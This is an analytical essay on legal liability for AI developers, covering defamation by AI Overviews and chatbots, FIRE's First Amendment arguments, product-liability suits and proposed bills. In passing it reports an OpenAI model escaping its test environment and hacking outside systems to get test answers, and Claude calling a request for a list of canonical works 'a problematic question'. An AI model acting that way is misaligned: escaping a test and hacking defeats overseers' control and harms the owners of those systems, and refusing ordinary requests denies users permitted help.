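The Regional Court of Munich gave a clearer answer on 28 May 2026, when it treated an AI Overview linking two publishers to scams as Google's own statement. Users could reach the false summary by searching for the companies and accepting Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the case as a novel theory of liability applied to an ordinary falsehood. Telling users to double-check the results did not shield Google from liability, according to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026).

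The injunction is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. It is also easier to win than American damages. German law allows a court to stop a false statement without finding the speaker at fault, so the Munich judges did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew.

The court differs more from FIRE on free speech. It held that a person's opinions may be protected but that an AI Overview is not, because an algorithm produces it, according to the trade magazine Security Management. FIRE also says that only people have rights, but concludes that the First Amendment protects people who use AI to create or receive information. Volokh goes further, saying that a chatbot's output deserves the same protection as *The New York Times*. Even with that protection, a developer could lose a libel suit, as the *Times* can.

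### Disclaimers

Google has argued in the Starbuck and Keene cases that its warnings stop reasonable users from taking AI output as fact. If that is right, almost no one can sue over a hallucination, since every major chatbot carries such a warning.

In *Large Libel Models*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh rejects the argument that warning users about errors protects a chatbot's developer from defamation claims. Users may agree to tolerate errors, but they cannot waive the rights of a person whom those errors defame. Admitting doubt does not make an accusation harmless either, so someone who repeats a rumour is liable even if he calls it a rumour. Similarly, a newspaper could not print that John Smith is a child molester and avoid liability by adding that this might be inaccurate. Labelling a text as fiction does protect its publisher, because the text then makes no factual claim,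 but developers do not want that label because they sell their chatbots as generally reliable.

*Walters* does not really contradict him. Riehl had more than a general warning, because ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document it then summarised. Small print under a search result, by contrast, gives readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. If the complaint is accurate, Wolf River's customers believed what they read and acted on it.

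Since *Walters*, two American judges have considered whether a disclaimer justifies dismissal, and neither has accepted that it does. Adams would not consider Google's warnings without evidence of what they said and which users saw them, and Durkin treated whether a disclaimer appeared at all as a disputed fact. Delaware law also does not require that a reader believed the statement. A developer can still win because of its disclaimer, but probably only after discovery.

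### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what the defendant knew, and no one at the developer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Wittes raised this problem on FIRE's podcast, saying that many legal tools depend on states of mind that an AI cannot have.

Courts have instead looked for the required state of mind in a person. Under the rule that Adams applied, a plaintiff who sues a company must show that the people there who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. In *Walters* there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would be false, and a general awareness that the model hallucinates was not enough. Very few public figures could win under that test if nobody had warned the developer.

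Starbuck had complained to Google on X in 2023 and 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him. He then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Adams held that these warnings might support a finding of actual malice, and that the legal department might include the people responsible for policing the output. Neither side had given her the letters to read.

The contents of the two letters could decide the case. Both predate all 22 statements, so they can only have reported earlier output. If they reported the Capitol riot story and Google's AI kept repeating it, someone at Google arguably knew it was false. If the AI instead kept inventing new crimes, Google knew only that its model tended to make things up about Starbuck. That is more specific than knowing that models hallucinate, but less specific than knowing that a particular statement is false. No American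 court has yet decided whether it amounts to recklessness.

### Volokh's rule

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh proposes a rule for developers who have been warned about false output. Suppose a man tells a developer that its chatbot attributes invented quotations to real newspapers and reports a federal prosecution of him that never took place. The developer can check both points with a search. It should then add the false claims to a list and use a filter to check each answer against the list before the user sees it, which doesn't require changing the model. A developer that does nothing is publishing a statement it knows is false or probably false, which is actual malice. One that takes reasonable steps is safe from a claim of knowing falsehood, even if a reworded version of the statement gets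 through.

The rule resembles the distributor liability that *Zeran* ended for online services, so it works only if Section 230 does not cover the output. The James Madison Institute generally favours immunity but sees "a possible, narrow lane" for suits over falsehoods that a model invents, and it cites Volokh's work in describing that lane.

Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 shows where the rule would be easy to apply and where it would not. He says that he complained to Google in May 2025 and that it apologised privately, yet in June 2026 an Overview again said he was serving life without parole, which a filter should have caught. By September the Overviews were allegedly calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he also denies. A filter based on a warning about murder would not have covered that phrase.

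The main objection to any such rule is that it encourages companies to delete true statements. In *Zeran*, the Fourth Circuit reasoned that a service liable for keeping posts but never for removing them will remove whatever anyone complains about. A politician with a criminal conviction could write to a developer and deny it, and the developer might find it cheaper to block the subject than to investigate. Volokh concedes that his filter would sometimes block harmless mentions of a person. In his Volokh Conspiracy post *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, which considers liability for negligent design, he expects companies to limit what their models write about real people, even though this would exclude some accurate information.

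The objection is weaker against Volokh's rule than it was in *Zeran*. AOL had no easy way to tell whether a stranger's post was true, whereas a developer can check whether any source exists for what its model wrote. If the model wrote that someone was convicted of a crime, for example, a real conviction would have left a record. Volokh also makes an exception for genuine disputes, so a developer that accurately reports a credible source's accusation would not have to investigate whenever the subject objects. A small developer may still decide not to pay anyone to make these checks and instead block every name in a complaint, because that is the cheapest way to comply.

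## Product liability, negligence and the chilling effect on developers

Since 2023 FIRE has shifted its argument from Section 230 to the First Amendment. Its fullest account of AI liability, Tyler Tone's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), does not invoke Section 230. It relies on *Sullivan*, under which a damages award for speech is government action, and on tort cases going back to 1959. This avoids the main weakness of FIRE's statutory argument, because a developer can raise the First Amendment without showing that someone else created the output.

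Tone also writes about a different kind of lawsuit, in which users or their families blame a chatbot for injury or death, and cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

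### Why ideas are not products

In 1988 two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to gather mushrooms, ate some that it described as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* the Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim. Strict product liability would have made the publisher pay even if it had been careful. The court reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. Tone explains that a reader could therefore bring a product claim over a binding that explodes but not over incorrect text.

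The usual reason for strict liability is that a car manufacturer can find, prevent and insure against a defect in the accelerator, while the buyer cannot inspect it. Tone argues that words are different because readers can weigh and reject an idea, and authors cannot foresee everything readers will do. The point about readers is doubtful even for the mushroom guide, which people buy because they cannot tell which mushrooms are safe. The point about authors is more convincing, especially for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

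Courts have applied the same reasoning to games and music. Sheila Watters sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide, saying he could no longer separate the game's fantasies from reality. The Sixth Circuit ruled against her because the alleged harm came from the game's storylines. It feared that the only way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it. In *McCollum v. CBS*, a California court rejected a similar claim over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution".

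*Winter* is less helpful to developers than Tone suggests. The Ninth Circuit distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for. Tone does not discuss that exception, though a chatbot is software. He also writes that plaintiffs seek to make developers liable for "any conceivable harm". But in many states, a plaintiff alleging a defective design must show that a safer design was feasible, which is a narrower demand.

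### Why publishers rarely owe a duty of care

The mushroom pickers also claimed negligence, which requires a duty of care. A psychiatrist owes a patient that duty, for example, but the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to its readers to check that a book is accurate. Tone lists similar rulings on nursing textbooks, a metalworking manual and diet advice. Judges often weigh the harm a new duty would do to society before they recognise it, and in these cases the harm was that publishers would withhold information.

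Tone's most recent example is a suit against Netflix. A girl killed herself after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series that depicts a teenager's suicide, and her family argued that Netflix had used its data to steer vulnerable children towards it. The court replied, "Without the content, there would be no claim." The ruling matters for AI because many plaintiffs suing developers also try to base their claims on a system's design instead of its content. FIRE filed a brief in the appeal.

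Tone concedes that a chatbot differs from a book because it holds a conversation, so he also compares it to a stranger who gives advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can ignore what he hears. Tone also quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who says courts tend to treat general online speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty.

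*Yania* is a poor precedent for many of the suits against developers. Its reasoning depends on the victim being an adult of sound mind, but some of the users who died were children, and other plaintiffs say a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. The comparison works better for an adult who asks how to fix a leaky roof, which is one of Tone's examples.

### The limits that FIRE accepts

Tone accepts that developers might be liable when a model gives tailored help with a crime. He contrasts a general bomb-making manual with a guide that tells ISIS how to blow up a particular building in Washington. Similarly, explaining how bank robberies work differs from coaching a robber through a specific job. Courts have allowed claims over a magazine's "gun for hire" advertisement and a manual for contract killers. A father now alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions"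 involving real companies and places before the son killed himself.

But Tone would keep this exception narrow. He argues that a developer of a general model has much less reason to foresee a particular attack than the publisher of the ISIS guide would. Repeated warnings might make the harm foreseeable, but they would not prove the developer intended it. The Supreme Court rejected claims that Twitter had aided terrorists, because the plaintiffs mostly accused it of failing to act.

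The Twitter case is a good defense against a claim of aiding and abetting, but negligence does not require intent. A user may also tell the chatbot exactly what he plans to do. Courts would then have to decide whether the developer had reason to foresee the harm even though none of its employees had read the conversation. They face the same kind of problem over actual malice.

A Florida case may test this. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that she replied in October that the First Amendment does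 not protect OpenAI from her claims. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

FIRE also accepts that the First Amendment may not protect what an AI agent does, as opposed to what it says. Tone's example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into outside computer systems to find the answers to the test. He would leave such cases to ordinary tort law. The journalist Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents. FIRE's theory gives it little ground to object to a bill confined to hacking. An agent that emails a libel to someone's employer would be harder to classify, because sending the email is both an action and speech.

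### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot that played the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss the case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

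Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had asked, but did not answer, whether a social network makes its own expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

Conway allowed product liability claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That resembles the distinction in *Winter*. But she also reasoned that the boy's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A plaintiff could describe almost any harmful output that way, so her distinction may protect very little.

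FIRE asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), Ari Cohn wrote that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, whatever tool is used. He argued that the rights at stake belong to the developer, who chooses the training material and adjusts the model, and to the user, whose prompts guide the conversation.

Cohn's best argument is that if chatbot output were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials or to mention the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. The argument is persuasive even if no developer intended a particular sentence, because users have their own right to receive information.

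Other parts of the brief are weaker. Cohn faulted Conway for overlooking developers' rights, but conceded in a footnote that the company had raised only its users' rights. He also argued that output cannot defame anyone unless it is speech. But the Munich court, applying German law, has since held Google responsible for output that the court did not treat as protected speech.

The brief also weakens FIRE's earlier argument about Section 230 by calling a language model "a product and transmitter of its developer's expression". Cohn mentioned the statute mainly to warn that an early ruling on a new technology can shape the law for decades, and he gave *Zeran* as his example.

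Conway refused to accept the brief, along with those of other outside groups, Cohn said in July 2025 on FIRE's *So to Speak* podcast. Cohn also raised an objection from tort law, that in most states a suicide breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. The parties have since settled, according to Daniel Lyons in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), so no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Lyons agrees with FIRE that Garcia's claim depended on what the chatbot said, whatever her lawyers called it. He thinks the claim would have faced strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and probably failed.

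Similar claims against OpenAI are still at an early stage. A court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge let another wrongful death suit go ahead alongside a related state case, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. No court appears to have ruled since September on whether OpenAI is liable in such a case.

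### The case for product liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. In a release from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that hurts a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. The comparison depends on the idea that words can be defective in the way a toy is, which the court rejected in *Winter*.

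The sponsors' argument about incentives is better. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, they say AI companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety. The bill would not prescribe particular precautions. A developer that had to pay for harm could choose its own, and it knows its model better than Congress does. Meetali Jain, founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, said liability makes companies consider safety throughout development, "not only when products fail". FIRE also expects liability to change what developers build, but fears that removing useful answers will be their cheapest option.

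Critics also say that a chatbot differs from a book because it stores information about its user. Garcia (2025) told senators about memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued in her lawsuit that the output was not human expression because people cannot control or fully examine the system that produces it.

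FIRE replies that interactivity is not new. In its brief, FIRE compares Character.AI to choose-your-own-adventure fiction and to talking with an actor who impersonates a character. The Netflix case helps FIRE more, because the plaintiffs there also alleged that a company had used personal data to target children. But Netflix recommended the same finished series to everyone, whereas a chatbot can write new sentences in response to what a particular child has confided.

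Megan Iorio, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took a middle position at a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of developers' choices are expressive but many are not. Corbin Barthold, of the technology trade group NetChoice, argued that even deciding how strongly a model contradicts its user is expressive. If he is right, a claim that a chatbot was designed to flatter a suicidal user would also face a First Amendment defense. Iorio's view would leave room for claims over design choices such as omitting age checks. FIRE also objects to laws that require age checks, because users would have to give up their anonymity.

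The AI LEAD Act does not seem to have moved since it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the last action listed by BillTrack50 (2025). Lawmakers have since considered other proposals. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported talks on making companies responsible for safe design. Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

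### How the chilling argument changed

In a 2023 question-and-answer page, FIRE predicted that "wholesale removal" of Section 230 protection would "smother AI in the crib", because fear of lawsuits over users' misdeeds would destroy the incentive to innovate. FIRE based this on its earlier warnings that social networks would stop hosting users' posts if they lost immunity.

By January 2025, FIRE was concerned that liability would make models' answers worse. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as first proposed, would have made developers liable for systems that might introduce a risk of "algorithmic discrimination". FIRE warned that developers would "handicap their models" to avoid any recommendation that someone might call discriminatory. Cohn later gave the example of a model that leaves out accurate crime statistics because they differ between groups. In June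 2025, Texas passed a much narrower law that requires intent to discriminate, so nobody has been able to test FIRE's prediction.

FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) repeated the warning that several kinds of bill would encourage developers to suppress lawful output. In RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel for AI, applied the argument to the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would restrict chatbots and bar minors from some of them. He wrote that developers cannot predict every output, so they would filter more speech than the bill targets.

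Tone gave the fullest version of this argument in August. A developer cannot review every answer the way a newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, so it would need imprecise tools that might block whole subjects. He expects developers to restrict practical advice first, because people act on it and can get hurt. The economics support his prediction, since a developer earns little from one correct answer about mushrooms but could lose millions of dollars over a single wrong one.

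A developer can still check answers automatically, as with Volokh's proposed libel filter, even if no employee reads them. FIRE's emphasis on unpredictability is also in tension with its brief in *Garcia*, where it said that developers train models to produce the outputs they intend. A developer can shape a model's general manner without foreseeing each sentence. But the less it controls a sentence, the less that sentence looks like its own expression, and the more FIRE has to rely on the rights of users.

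### What developers have restricted

Defamation complaints provide the clearest example of lost speech. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison. The block probably prevented further libels of Hood, but it also blocked true statements about him and anyone else with his name. Volokh's filter, which targets particular false claims, would have blocked less lawful speech.

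In November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. The ban ended harmless storytelling along with conversations that might have endangered a child. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many teenagers the chatbots had hurt or helped, and where those teenagers went afterwards.

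Developers can also block an individual user instead of restricting a topic for everyone. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The block also prevented him from using ChatGPT lawfully, but it did not affect other users. This was possible because the woman had identified him. If a developer has not identified the users who might cause harm, it may have to use the broader restrictions that FIRE fears.

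Developers restrict some outputs for reasons other than the risk of lawsuits. On FIRE's podcast, Barthold recalled that Anthropic's chatbot Claude once called a request for ten key works of the Western canon "a problematic question". He said it later answered because nobody wanted the refusal. Customers can push a developer to loosen overcautious restrictions, but they have less influence when an answer might lead to a lawsuit against the company.

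The AI industry has meanwhile grown despite uncertainty about Section 230 and dozens of lawsuits. Coleman wrote in May 2026 that well over half of Americans have used chatbots. But Congress never removed the immunity, so FIRE's 2023 prediction has not been tested directly, and developers may have invested expecting the First Amendment to protect them. The growth of companies that can afford years of litigation is also weak evidence about smaller ones, which may have dropped a medical or legal chatbot before launching it.
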